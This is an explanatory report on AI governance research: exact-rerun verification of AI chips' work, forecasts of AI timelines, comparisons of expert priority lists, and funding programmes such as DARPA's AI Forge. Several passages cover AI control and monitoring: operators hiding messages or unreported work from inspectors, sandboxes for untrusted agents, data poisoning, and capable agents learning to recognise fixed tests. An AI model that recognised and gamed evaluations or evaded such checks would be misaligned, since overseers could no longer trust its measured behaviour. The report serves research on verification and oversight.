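O'Gara and colleagues list open questions for each of the four but do not rank the four or set deadlines for them. One question is how an owner can replace a broken chip if a mechanism allows it to communicate only with a fixed group of other chips. Another is how a chip can hold a private key that its owner can't read. An owner who copied the key to a second chip could leave that chip in an approved country to answer location checks while running the original elsewhere.

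O'Gara and colleagues consider major changes to chip designs less promising than devices or software that owners can add to existing chips, because design changes could take several years to reach production. Meanwhile, manufacturers are selling more and more chips without governance mechanisms, so every year of delay leaves a larger stock that is hard to govern.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, went further and estimated how long such work would take. By its estimates, devices outside the chip, such as recorders on network cables, might take as little as several months of focused effort. Chips with new built-in functions would take several years to make up a meaningful share of the world's AI hardware. A "crash program" could make a few key data centres verifiable in about a year, and a more robust system covering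 more data centres would take one to three years of intense work.

The estimates depend on a neutral data centre that does not exist yet. Both systems that Harack and colleagues propose need this centre, which two rival countries would build and guard together. One country would bring its confidential records and the other its secret tests, and the centre would reveal only whether the records passed. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that it is "not yet fully clear" that anyone can build one. Their seven research directions include developing a roadmap for the centre, testing confidential computing against extremely sophisticated attacks, and building devices that record network traffic.

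The near-term actions they propose for governments are less ambitious. Governments could track AI chips, develop their own evaluations and keep parts of them secret, and let academics from rival countries discuss verification. They could also avoid building AI data centres next to advanced weapons, since no military would want foreign inspectors there. Most of this needs no new technology, so governments could start before they know which kind of verification will work.

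By May 2026, specialists had found a smaller first goal in proving which version of a model is running, the problem Bucknall had raised in March. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that this was one of the applications that received considerable attention at a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, which FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held on 17 May. The organisers consider it feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Developers have a reason to install the tool even without a treaty or law, because they also want to know that nobody has tampered with their models.

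The participants compared several ways of doing this. Confidential computing is already available in some AI chips, but users have to trust the manufacturer, and current versions are not suitable for the largest models. Cryptographic proofs need less trust but have been many orders of magnitude slower than running the model. Readings from power sensors are hard to fake from inside the data centre, but they give only a rough picture. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the model's work and compare the results, and researchers have made some of the clearest progress on this method.

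### How researchers learned to rerun a chip's work exactly

Researchers in this field have long asked how to check which computation a chip performed. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), which also grew out of a workshop, covered secure hardware and precise measurement of computing power. In 2024, O'Gara and colleagues' participants asked which measurements would best identify a chip's work and how secure hardware could be used to confirm them. When two people run the same model on the same question, their results often differ slightly, which complicates the seemingly simpler method of rerunning the work.

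The differences come from rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, adds the other 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. An AI chip does an enormous number of such additions, and their order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip processes together (the batch size).

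If an inspector has to accept small differences, a dishonest operator could encode secret messages in the outputs, or add unreported requests to a batch and blame the mismatch on rounding.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab published software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size. With it, a model with 8 billion parameters gave identical answers 1,000 times in a row. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the resulting loss of throughput at about 61.5%, which another team later reduced to about 34%.

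Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, puts the cost of the earlier method at only about 20% but shows that operators can avoid it altogether. They don't have to change the order of addition if the inspector knows enough to reproduce it. Cankaya found that the operator has to record five things:

- the type of chip;
- the exact model;
- how the chips divide the work;
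- the versions of the software;
- the batch size at each step.

Most of these rarely change. The batch size does, but recording it takes only one number per step.

Cankaya then built a program that imitates the chips' rounding on ordinary processors, so an inspector would not need the same hardware. In a test on part of a small language model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. For another part, it matched four types of Nvidia chip exactly. The inspector can therefore treat any mismatch as a failed check instead of deciding how large an error to allow.

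An inspector also does not need to rerun everything. If a share *p* of the operator's records is false and the inspector checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If 1% of the records are false, checking 300 gives a 95% chance of finding a false one, whether the operator has a million records or a trillion. But if only one record in a million is false, the inspector has to check about 3 million for the same chance. The method is therefore good at catching large-scale cheating. In the working paper on the full system, Cankaya asks experts how much covert computing would matter. Inspectors need an answer to that question before they can work out how many records to check.

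The result came 22 months after the hardware workshop, but not from the questions on its list. For this mechanism, the participants had asked about metrics, secure hardware, cryptographic proofs and ways to check datasets, but not about rounding errors. A funder who had funded only work on the listed questions might have missed this solution.

### What an exact match leaves open

Cankaya's program imitates only "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every word, while most frontier models use only some of their parameters at a time. Extending the program to these models seems feasible, because they also gave repeatable results, with one exception, when Cankaya ran them twice on the same chips. The exception used a compressed number format that made the order of addition depend on which part of the chip finished first, and no record could help an inspector reproduce that order.

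Rounding does not always reveal extra requests either. Cankaya found that when a model read prompts of more than about 4,000 words or word fragments, the results no longer depended on the batch size. The operator could then add an unreported request without changing the numbers that the inspector checks.

Training is harder to check than everyday use because it involves more operations whose order can vary. Cankaya did not test it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method that reruns parts of training, but the method must still allow for small errors, which grow as the rerun parts get longer. Shorter parts would reduce the errors but slow training, because the developer would have to record its state more often. This is a serious gap because many proposed agreements concern training.

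Other researchers are trying to avoid rounding altogether. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical results on ordinary processors and AI chips by using only whole numbers. But it compares the method's speed only with a slower version of the same method, so it is unclear how much speed a company would lose by switching.

A cryptographic proof would let an inspector check a result without having the model. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), checking a proof for a model with 70 billion parameters took 46 seconds, but running the model and producing the proof took about 13.9 hours. Almost all of that time went into running the model in a form suitable for proof. The proof also covered only five of the 163 pieces of the calculation. If those five were chosen at random and one of the 163 was false, the chance of catching it would be about 3%. Repeated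 checks would raise that chance, but the method is much too slow for a chatbot.

The largest gap is work that the operator never reports. Inspectors can confirm a record by rerunning the work exactly, but this can't show them whether the records are complete. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters or leaves a cluster, so that inspectors could check the operator's list against it. MIRI has also studied whether signals from the chips can reveal hidden training. Neither approach would help with a data centre that inspectors don't know about. Baker and colleagues would rely on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers for those cases.

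### How a forecast changes the goal

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its AI timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They base much of their case on an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI.

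The researcher Ege Erdil expects advanced AI to take longer. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. These dates are not directly comparable because they refer to different milestones, but they are far enough apart to affect which governance tools could be ready in time.

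| Tool | Estimated or required time | Ready if work began in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| System added to existing hardware | Weeks or months (Cankaya's requirement) | 2027 |
| Verification of a few key data centres | About one year (Harack and colleagues) | Late 2027 |
| A more robust system for more data centres | One to three years (Harack and colleagues) | Late 2027 to late 2029 |
| Meters inside most AI chips | 18 months to 4 years of R&D, then 4 years to spread (Ansari) | Mid-2032 to late 2034 |

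Meters built into chips would arrive about five years after the AI Futures Project's date, but well before Erdil's median. Someone who expects superhuman AI researchers in 2027 would therefore put money into devices for existing chips and into measures that need little technology, such as whistleblower protection.

Someone setting near-term goals might also require less of the tools. A reader who commented on *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* argued that a near-term defence doesn't have to prove what a chip did, as long as it can raise a warning. Rough classification of workloads could then be the main tool instead of a supplement. This approach risks false alarms, and Cankaya warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if inspectors treated every technical fault as a violation.

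Both forecasts support funding the quicker tools now. Even on Erdil's view, there is a one-in-five chance of extremely capable AI before 2029, and only those tools could be ready by then. The choice of forecast matters more for chip designs, which make sense only if there is a good chance that the world will have time to use them.

Forecasts also change faster than hardware, so a team that starts designing a chip for one deadline will probably have a different deadline before it finishes. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines in August, and the sharp change came three months later. The group has also overestimated the pace of progress before.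 In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the pace in their earlier scenario, an estimate they later revised to about 75%.

The deadline also depends partly on the tools. The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, but countries would be more willing to agree to one if they could check that their rivals were complying. A slowdown would have its own deadline. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two countries to pause frontier AI. As computing power grows during the pause, a country that cheats could reach the frontier sooner, leaving its rival less time to respond. In one example, cooperation remains sustainable for 18.9 months. An inspection that takes a year to uncover cheating might be fast enough at the start of such a pause but too slow near its end.

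### Deadlines for interpretability and automated research

AI companies have also set dated goals for safety research that could supply governance tools. In July 2023, OpenAI gave its Superalignment team four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people, but it disbanded the team in May 2024. In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. That deadline is now very close, but people could still disagree about what "reliably" and "most" require.

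OpenAI's goals for automating research are similarly hard to assess. The blog Astral Codex Ten noted the company's "internal goal" of an "automated AI research intern" and then a "true automated AI researcher". The target dates were September 2026 and March 2028. The first date has passed, but "intern" does not specify a task or an acceptable rate of mistakes, so OpenAI and a sceptic could disagree about whether the same system met the goal.

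Heim's hope for more verification work within a year or two was easier to check, and it came true. MIRI alone published four papers on the subject in June 2026. But researchers could meet that goal without producing a usable tool. Anthropic's commitment to build a prototype of "provable inference" is more useful because it specifies what the tool should do. The prototype would sign a model's outputs so that others could trace them to a specific set of parameters. An outsider could test it by secretly swapping the model and checking whether the signature still passed.

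## Which topics the expert lists emphasise

The three most detailed expert lists emphasise different topics. Evaluations dominate the top of the 2025 IAPS survey. Participants in the Irregular and RAND workshop gave their highest importance score to a national strategy for deterring the theft or sabotage of AI. The 2026 Singapore Consensus does not rank topics, but it gives new prominence to open-weight models and societal resilience.

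### Ten topics compared

The table compares the lists on ten topics. For the survey and the workshop, it uses only importance, because the two teams measured difficulty differently. When several items fit a topic, the table uses the highest-ranked one.

- **High:** the item is among the ten most important in the survey or workshop. For Singapore, the executive summary presents the topic as a key update, or the note for policymakers lists it as recurring across all policy areas.
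- **Present:** the topic has an entry or passage but does not qualify as high or low.
- **Low:** the best match is in the bottom quarter of the survey's 76 ranked areas. Only the survey can produce this mark, since Singapore has no scores and Gekker and colleagues published scores for just 20 of the workshop's 68 projects.
- **Absent:** there is no entry. For the workshop, this means no match among those 20, so the topic may have scored badly or never come up.

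| Topic | 2025 survey | 2026 workshop | 2026 Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | High: tests for deception (joint 3rd) | Present: modelling and testing how AI could attack its host systems | High |
| Oversight of agents | High: monitoring (joint 5th) | High: permission frameworks (3rd) | High |
| Multi-agent risks | High: multi-agent security (joint 7th) | Absent | Present |
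| Protection of model weights (parameters) | High: access control (joint 3rd) | High: tamper-proof hardware (9th) | Absent |
| Confidential computing | High (joint 7th) | High (4th) | Present |
| Incident sharing | Absent | High: information-sharing organisations (7th) | High |
| Open-weight safeguards | Present: filtering training data (joint 30th) | Absent | High |
| Verification | Present: monitoring built into chips (joint 55th) | High: auditing protocols (8th) | High |
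| Societal resilience | Absent | Present: incident response plans | High |
| Basic theory | Low: theory of deep learning (joint 71st) | Absent | Absent |

Matching items to topics takes some judgement. In the survey, for example, "verification" covers chips that report on their own use, while in the workshop it covers protocols for auditing a company's security. So few people rated each area in the survey that a few different ratings could also change its ranks.

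### What recurs

Oversight of AI agents is the only topic that is high on all three lists, but the panels had different work in mind. Survey respondents rated tools that track what agents do. The workshop's third-placed project would limit in advance what agents may do, by giving them narrow permissions that people can set by policy. The Singapore contributors wanted both, along with sandboxes (closed environments where an agent's mistakes stay contained). A funder who wants to support monitoring tools can therefore cite the survey and the Singapore list, but not the workshop's score, which was for a project on permissions.

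The two scoring panels match more closely on confidential computing. They rated nearly the same thing, and both found it important but relatively hard. In the survey, it tied for 7th of 76 areas on importance and for 46th on tractability. In the workshop, it came fourth on importance and had the lowest cost-effectiveness of the 20 projects with published scores. Even so, the survey's average tractability score of 3.43 leans slightly towards agreement that $10 million would bring measurable progress.

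The two panels worked separately but may not be fully independent. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, co-wrote the workshop study, and O'Brien and colleagues thank him for his help. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can check how many people took part in both.

In the workshop study, the technology's main purpose is to protect models, code and data from theft. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* offers another reason to fund it by including it among hardware tools that could let a company or country prove that it is keeping a commitment without revealing its secrets. A government might therefore pay for the technology as security and later use it to check an agreement.

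Protecting model weights ranks high in both scored lists, but the Singapore text has no entry on preventing their theft. The text does not explain the omission. This may be because its subject is making AI systems safe rather than keeping them secret. Theft may also be an awkward subject for a conference that brings American and Chinese developers together.

Basic theory, in the sense of the mathematics of deep learning, gets low priority in every expert list. But the two areas that averaged a perfect 5 for importance in the survey both involve a good deal of basic science: forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow, and understanding how language models reason. Only three people rated the importance of each area, probably the same three, because both areas belong to one category. Their answers still suggest that experts can value basic understanding highly when they see its connection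 to a danger.

### Why evaluations lead one list and deterrence another

Part of the explanation is that the survey left out policy, so respondents could not vote for a deterrence strategy or government intelligence sharing, the workshop's two most important projects. The workshop's top ten also includes public-private investment and organisations for sharing information. Without these four government and institutional projects, permission frameworks for agents would come first on the workshop's list and confidential computing second.

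Evaluations are still missing from that shortened list, which points to a second difference in scope. The workshop was about AI security, and tests for biological weapons or deception, which scored highly in the survey, fall largely outside that subject. The workshop's scores therefore do not show that its participants thought these tests unimportant.

Six of the survey's top ten areas are dangerous-capability evaluations, largely because of the scoring rule. Only two of the six stay in the top ten when the areas are ranked by importance alone.

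| Survey area | Rank by promise score | Rank by importance alone |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | 44th | Joint 3rd |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 2nd | Joint 5th |
| Confidential computing | 23rd | Joint 7th |
| Supply-chain integrity | 41st | Joint 7th |
| Tests of cyberattack and defence abilities | 5th | Joint 11th |
| Protecting model parameters and encryption keys | 31st | Joint 11th |
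| Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 6th | Joint 16th |

Four of the ten most important areas are about security: access control, confidential computing, supply-chain integrity and multi-agent security. So the survey's respondents and the workshop's participants disagreed less about what matters than their headline rankings suggest. Evaluations rank first in the survey largely because respondents thought $10 million would achieve a lot there.

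The workshop's scoring rule also favoured deterrence, which ranked above confidential computing only because the rule gave so much extra weight to scores of 5.

Differences between the participants are another plausible explanation. Most of the workshop's participants came from industry or government, while about half of the survey's respondents were academics. Officials might naturally think of deterrence and intelligence. This explanation can't be tested with the published data, because neither team published ratings by sector and the survey had too few officials for a comparison. A proper test would give both groups the same list and the same questions.

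The effect of the date is also hard to isolate. The survey closed in March 2025, and the other two documents appeared in July 2026, after AI agents had spread widely and open-weight models had become much more capable. The best evidence comes from Singapore, where the organisers ran a similar exercise a year after the first. The second report attributes the new emphasis on societal resilience to the growing number of incidents, which supports the idea that events change priorities. But the committee had also gained new members, who could also have changed the priorities.

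### Privacy, fairness, jobs and countries with few seats

All three lists have little on privacy, fairness and work, for different reasons. The survey's 20 areas under privacy, fairness, ethics and accountability all received too few ratings to be ranked, although O'Brien and colleagues had invited roughly equal numbers of experts across their categories. They think one reason may be the large share of machine-learning academics among respondents.

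None of the survey's 105 areas is about AI's effect on jobs, and none of the workshop's 20 published projects is about jobs, fairness or personal privacy.

The Singapore text lists labour, inequality and privacy among the effects that researchers could study in field tests. It describes work on AI's effects on society as "greatly under-emphasized" in current research and names understanding these effects as a priority. Yet the note for policymakers has no section on workers. The closest section, "AI agents in the economy", is about making agents reliable and secure enough for businesses to adopt.

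This matters most for people far from where AI companies develop their models. The Singapore paper calls for safety tests that work across many languages, which would help countries whose languages rarely appear in training data. The survey included fairness across languages and cultures, but that area was one of the 20 without a score.

The choice of participants could strongly affect the workshop's priorities. The participants' top project was for the US government to clarify how it would deter other nations from stealing or sabotaging AI, for example with sanctions. That is a reasonable priority for a country with leading AI developers, but a country with no leading models to steal would have little reason to put it first and might care more about whether imported systems work for its own population.

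### The case for wider social priorities

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, took a much broader view. Partnership on AI's *Six AI Governance Priorities for 2026* drew on a steering committee of 20 people, including staff from Google, Microsoft, the BBC, the OECD and several civil society organisations. The priorities are:

- security and privacy safeguards for AI agents;
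- better documentation and public reporting;
- shared international baselines;
- protection of human voices and trustworthy information;
- public understanding of AI and support for workers;
- clearer goals for national AI sovereignty.

The first three overlap with the technical lists. On agents, for example, the organisation wants better tests, monitoring and ways to trace responsibility, but it also wants researchers to work out how monitoring can respect privacy. Monitoring and privacy conflict because a tool that records everything an agent does will often record its user's private affairs too.

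The last three topics are mostly missing from the technical lists. Partnership on AI argues that governments lack rigorous data on which tasks AI can do well, so they base their policies on work on speculation. It recommends measuring this across sectors and job categories, and studying which workers and communities are most exposed. On sovereignty, it argues that countries should judge their choices by the benefits to citizens, not only by how much of the technology they own or build.

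Three members of the steering committee (Rumman Chowdhury, Elham Tabassi and Sebastian Hallensleben) also contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, so they worked on one document that makes workers a priority and another that barely mentions them. Three people among more than 100 could not have decided the Singapore text, but the overlap suggests that a list's topics depend on what the organisers ask as well as on whom they invite.

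In June 2025, Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, and colleagues presented a roadmap for AI policy research that grew out of a summit in Stockholm the previous November. Digital Watch's *WS #288 An AI Policy Research Roadmap for Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) records the session. The roadmap's priorities include cross-border governance, ways to measure both benefits and risks, early regulation, public participation, and the needs of particular sectors. Its principles include human and planetary welfare, inclusivity, and fair economic growth.

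Dignum argued that researchers should begin with "question zero", whether AI is the best option at all, because people and organisations choose how to build and use it. The technical panels instead assumed that people would go on building and using AI, and their members compared ways of making it safer or more secure.

At the same session, for example, Jason Tucker, who studies AI and global health, argued that governments are moving resources from underfunded public healthcare into AI in the hope of a quick fix. Tucker said AI's benefits reach only some areas of medicine and some people. A panel that compared only tests for medical AI could identify the best test but miss that a hospital needed more nurses.

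Technical panels can also define harm in ways that exclude some of the people affected. O'Brien and colleagues asked whether a research area would reduce the risk of losing more than 100 lives or $10 billion. If a faulty benefits system wrongly took $20,000 from each of 50,000 families, the loss would be $1 billion, a tenth of the financial threshold. The threshold also doesn't count the loss of rights or privacy.

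However, some everyday harms are large enough to meet the survey's threshold. Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026) describes a three-day meeting in the United States that included labour advocates and faith communities as well as technologists and security experts. It puts the domestic cost of AI-powered fraud at hundreds of billions of dollars. Even a tenth of that would meet the threshold, but none of the survey's 105 areas is specifically about fraud.

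The meeting's recommendations included immediate action on fraud and child safety, independent verification of AI systems, and preparation for job losses. Verification therefore appealed to a mixed group as well as to security experts. In one exercise, participants responded to a scenario in which AI could replace every job by 2030. They started with ideas such as retraining and unemployment insurance but ended up asking what human participation in the economy is for, a question that scoring topics for importance or tractability would not have answered.

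The Partnership on AI committee and the roadmap speakers both discussed global inequality, but few of them came from the countries it disadvantages. Only one organisation on the committee's list is based in Latin America (Argentina's Asociación por los Derechos Civiles), and none is based in Africa. A member of Tanzania's parliament was listed to speak at the roadmap session but could not attend, and the other listed speakers worked in Europe or North America.

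### The case for a narrow technical scope

Experts are most useful when they judge things they know. An engineer can estimate whether $10 million would improve a test for cyberattack abilities, but has no special authority on whether safer chips matter more than unemployment insurance, which depends on values as well as facts. O'Brien and colleagues kept to one kind of intervention to examine it in detail, and they suggest separate surveys on governance and social questions.

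A narrow scope can also make agreement easier. Researchers from rival countries can all support better ways to find dangerous abilities in a model, but they would probably find it harder to agree on labour rights or on how much of the AI industry each country should control. Joanna Bryson, a speaker at the roadmap session, warned that powerful interests would probably capture a single global governance structure. On this view, differences over social policy are sometimes worth keeping, while a reliable test can be useful under many different laws.

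The wider lists are also harder to turn into research budgets. Partnership on AI's six priorities contain about 30 actions, from piloting ways to monitor agents to exploring new business models for the media. It does not rank them or estimate their costs. The roadmap's themes are broader still. The Singapore text has the same weakness, but many of its entries name a method that a researcher could start to improve.

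Experts can support a narrow scope without believing that technical tools are enough. The Singapore paper says that technical solutions alone will be "far from sufficient", and that better tools do little to distribute AI's benefits fairly or to check power. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that future work include the wider public, perhaps through workshops or surveys. Both positions are consistent with technical panels ranking tools while elected governments decide what the tools are for.

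The argument for a narrow scope is a much weaker reason to neglect privacy, fairness and work, because parts of all three are technical. Auditing a model for discrimination and monitoring an agent without compromising its user's privacy both require methods and measurements. Evaluations much like those the technical panels already favour would provide data on which tasks AI can do. O'Brien and colleagues' method could rank such projects without changing its formula, but the raters would have to include enough economists, privacy researchers and people who know the affected communities to produce a score.

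## How priority lists shape research funding

A priority list affects research only if a funder acts on it. In 2026, three projects tried to connect expert advice to research funding. The White House chose the broad fields for AI Forge, an American programme, before any panel met. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, held a meeting on AI security at a public funder's request. In Paris, two organisations asked researchers and funders what holds back research on AI-enabled cyberattacks. So far, only AI Forge has attached grants to its list.

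### AI Forge began with a White House plan

In July 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which called for a programme on "AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". Interpretability research studies why an AI system behaves as it does. Control research studies how to keep the system doing what its operators intend, and robustness research studies how to keep it working under deliberate attack. Breaking Defense reports that the plan called for this work because specialists often can't explain a model's output, which makes it hard to use a model where lives are at stake.

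The plan also named DARPA, the US defence research agency, to lead the programme, with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government. AI Forge launched in June 2026 with the same three agencies and the same three fields. Its guide for researchers, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), quotes the relevant sentence from the plan.

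The experts who joined later therefore never compared these fields with others, such as confidential computing, which both the IAPS survey and the Irregular and RAND workshop rated important.

The agencies held a workshop in January 2026 to agree on specific challenges within the three fields. The participants came from eight frontier AI companies, more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, and other parts of government. DARPA reports that they reached consensus, but it does not publish any votes or name the companies. It mentions no university researchers at the workshop, although universities will do the research.

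DARPA argues for public money on the grounds that companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no immediate profit. Yet according to the programme's web page, DARPA's *AI Forge*, companies that take part can expand their "national security credibility" and help shape how people verify future AI systems. Companies know their models' weaknesses well, so there was good reason to invite them. But companies that sell AI systems helped choose the challenges, including some that concern the tests officials would use to approve such systems.

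### What the 15 challenges involve

The guide lists five challenges in each field, in no order of importance. The challenges concern military and intelligence work, but solving several of them would also help civilian regulators.

One challenge is finding the cause of a failure without seeing inside the model. Suppose an AI agent orders the wrong supplies at step 200 of a task because it misread a message at step 12. Researchers would need tools to record the agent's actions, trace the error back to the message and test that explanation, for example by rerunning the task with a clearer message. Auditors who can see only a model's inputs and outputs need such tools too.

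Another challenge is to build secure sandboxes that limit what an untrusted agent can do. Checking every action in advance could make the agent too slow to be useful. DARPA suggests requiring advance approval only for high-stakes actions and using later monitoring and statistical audits for the rest. A sandbox would also have to stop an agent from mixing secret and public data.

The provenance challenge is to keep a full record of where an AI system came from and how it has changed. Before officials use a system, they should be able to find out exactly what is running, which parts AI wrote, what has changed since the last version and how those changes affect the risk. Finding out exactly what is running is close to the problem Ben Bucknall raised about chatbots.

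DARPA also wants tests that predict how an agent will perform in real use. Today's fixed tests often fail to do this, partly because capable agents can learn to recognise them. Testers would instead disrupt the agent's surroundings and see how it copes. They would also estimate the risk of rare disasters, because an agent can have an excellent average score even if its one failure in 1,000 tasks kills someone.

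DARPA concedes that nobody can realistically guarantee that training data from the whole internet are free of poisoned files. The challenge is therefore to limit the harm a few malicious files can do, even if nobody finds them.

The challenge on continual learning, where a system keeps learning while in use, rests on a more debatable judgement. An enemy could slowly corrupt such a system by feeding it misleading data. DARPA nevertheless holds that the operational benefits outweigh the risks, so researchers have to make continual learning secure. A panel with different members might first have asked whether military systems should keep learning in the field at all.

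The 15 challenges describe what a tool should do but include no measurable targets. For example, researchers must build tools that let operators "accurately predict" a model's behaviour, but DARPA doesn't specify how accurately. None of them is about locating chips or finding hidden training, two of the main problems in verifying AI development.

### From a challenge to a grant

DARPA then asked American universities what they could contribute. Under its request, *AI Forge Program* (2026), each university could send one response and had to rank the three fields by its own interest. DARPA received nearly 130 responses. Matthew Marge, DARPA's programme manager, wrote in a letter reproduced in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* that the responses would inform the first call for proposals.

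GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page by the company that runs the programme's online platform, describes how a proposal becomes a grant:

1. A university submits a five-page abstract on one challenge to Riverside Research, the nonprofit that administers the programme.
2. The programme's Governing Council invites some of the teams to present their ideas at a "Pitch Day".
3. The council selects the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates their contracts.
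4. The winners work for 12 months and then demonstrate their results to the council.

A university can submit only one abstract per cycle. A university with strong teams in both interpretability and robustness has to choose between them before the council sees either proposal, although members of the losing team can still join another university's bid. Universities therefore do some of the ranking themselves, and each can use its own criteria.

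The Governing Council makes the most important decision by choosing which of the 15 challenges to fund. DARPA expected to make "several" awards a year, and even ten would leave at least five challenges without a project. GovSignals lists 13 government sponsors, including NSF, the Army and Cyber Command, but does not name the council's members.

DARPA first mentioned projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, but the first cycle had a cap of $1.5 million. Computing costs are separate. Teams estimate the computing power and model access they need, and the programme provides these through the cloud. Teams are expected to release their results under open-source licences that let almost anyone use them, including AI companies. Only US citizens and permanent residents can lead a project.

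The first call had closed by late August 2026, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*. The platform still showed no active projects then, and no awards appear to have become public since. The list determined what universities could propose, but it is too early to say what research will result.

### Nine challenges replace fifteen

DARPA promised to update the challenges every six months because the field changes quickly. By November 2026, the programme had a second list, set out in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*. The list has nine challenges and includes a fourth field, AI assurance, which covers the evidence that a system can be trusted for a particular job.

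| Field | First list (June 2026) | Second list (by November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Interpretability** | Causes of behaviour inside models; causes of failures after many steps; automated explanations; explaining agents; evaluating AI that does science | Predicting failures; establishing what caused them |
| **Control** | Models that follow intent and know their limits; provenance; sandboxes; intervention during use; tests that predict performance | Enforcing limits on agents; checking that people can still steer them as goals change; controlling autonomous research |
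| **Robustness** | Poisoned data; adaptive attackers; groups of agents; continual learning; benchmarks | Withstanding adaptive attackers; keeping AI secure and available during and after an attack |
| **Assurance** | None | Verifying scientific results beyond human expertise; keeping the case for trust up to date |

Some of DARPA's changes between June and November regrouped existing topics. For example, evaluating AI that does science moved from interpretability to assurance. The challenge on controlling autonomous research is a bigger change. In June, DARPA mentioned AI scientists that go wrong as one use for sandboxes, but by November the subject had its own challenge. Provenance, continual learning and groups of agents lost their separate headings, though researchers may still be able to propose work on them under the broader new ones.

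Projects last 12 months and the first call had closed only that summer, so the revision came too early to draw on the programme's results. It must have been based on new events or new opinions. Frequent revision keeps the list current, but a team's challenge may have been dropped months before the team demonstrates its results. A university that loses in one cycle can apply again only if its idea fits the next cycle's challenges.

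### A funder pays for an agenda

NSF took a different approach by paying the National Academies for advice before offering any grants for the research itself. NSF's award record, *EAGER*, lists $250,000 for a workshop and an "issue paper" on securing AI, about a sixth of the maximum for one AI Forge project in the first cycle.

The workshop took place in Washington and online on 20 and 21 April 2026. Its programme, the National Academies' *Securing AI Systems* (2026), has seven sessions. After an introduction, speakers discussed:

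- what "AI security" means and how it differs from cybersecurity and AI safety;
- who might attack AI systems, and how;
- which established security practices still work for AI;
- how to secure AI agents;
- how to measure AI security.

Each of these sessions combined a panel with a discussion open to the audience. In the last session, the moderators summarised what they had heard and everyone discussed research priorities. The programme allowed 50 minutes for this and lists no vote or scoring. Participants could therefore raise many ideas but had little time to compare them.

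University researchers had a much larger role than in the AI Forge workshop, making up seven of the 18 panellists in the five main sessions. Microsoft, Meta and Qualcomm also sent speakers, but nobody on the programme worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Ellen Zegura, who is responsible for NSF's AI funding strategy, opened the meeting, and staff from NSF and DARPA moderated two of the discussions, so officials who decide on future grants could hear the arguments directly, regardless of what the final paper says.

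D'Amico (2026) says in *Securing AI Systems*, the National Academies' account of the event, that the issue paper will outline research priorities and gaps to help coordinate the field. The Academies' task description, *Toward a Research Agenda for Securing Artificial Intelligence*, limits the paper mainly to protecting AI systems, rather than using AI to attack or defend other computers. In August 2026 the Academies still listed the paper as in progress, and it does not appear to have come out since.

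The National Academies' *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* announces a "rapid expert consultation" on AI's effects on cybersecurity, which a family fund paid for. It is separate from the research agenda that NSF requested, though the two are easy to confuse. The acknowledgements include thanks to the forum that organised the April meeting for a discussion that spring.

### Five obstacles to research on AI and cyberattacks

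The Paris consultation started from the problems researchers face in their work. The Paris Peace Forum, which brings governments and other organisations together on global problems, ran it with CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety. It opened with a roundtable in Paris in February 2026. Researchers then had until 19 May to answer a written questionnaire, and the organisers also consulted funders. The Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026), a white paper from July, reports the results. It describes five obstacles:

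- **Different ideas of the threat.** Cybersecurity specialists reason from past incidents, while AI safety researchers try to anticipate abilities that nobody has seen yet.
- **Tests that others can't reproduce.** There is no agreed standard for adequate evidence, so results from different teams are hard to compare.
- **Access that developers control.** Most independent researchers can study the best models only on terms that the developers set and can withdraw.
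- **Too little computing power.** Models often do better when testers spend more on computing, so a team with a small budget may underestimate what a model can do.
- **Few people with both skills.** The work requires knowledge of machine learning and practical security, but funding and publication reward people who stay in one field.

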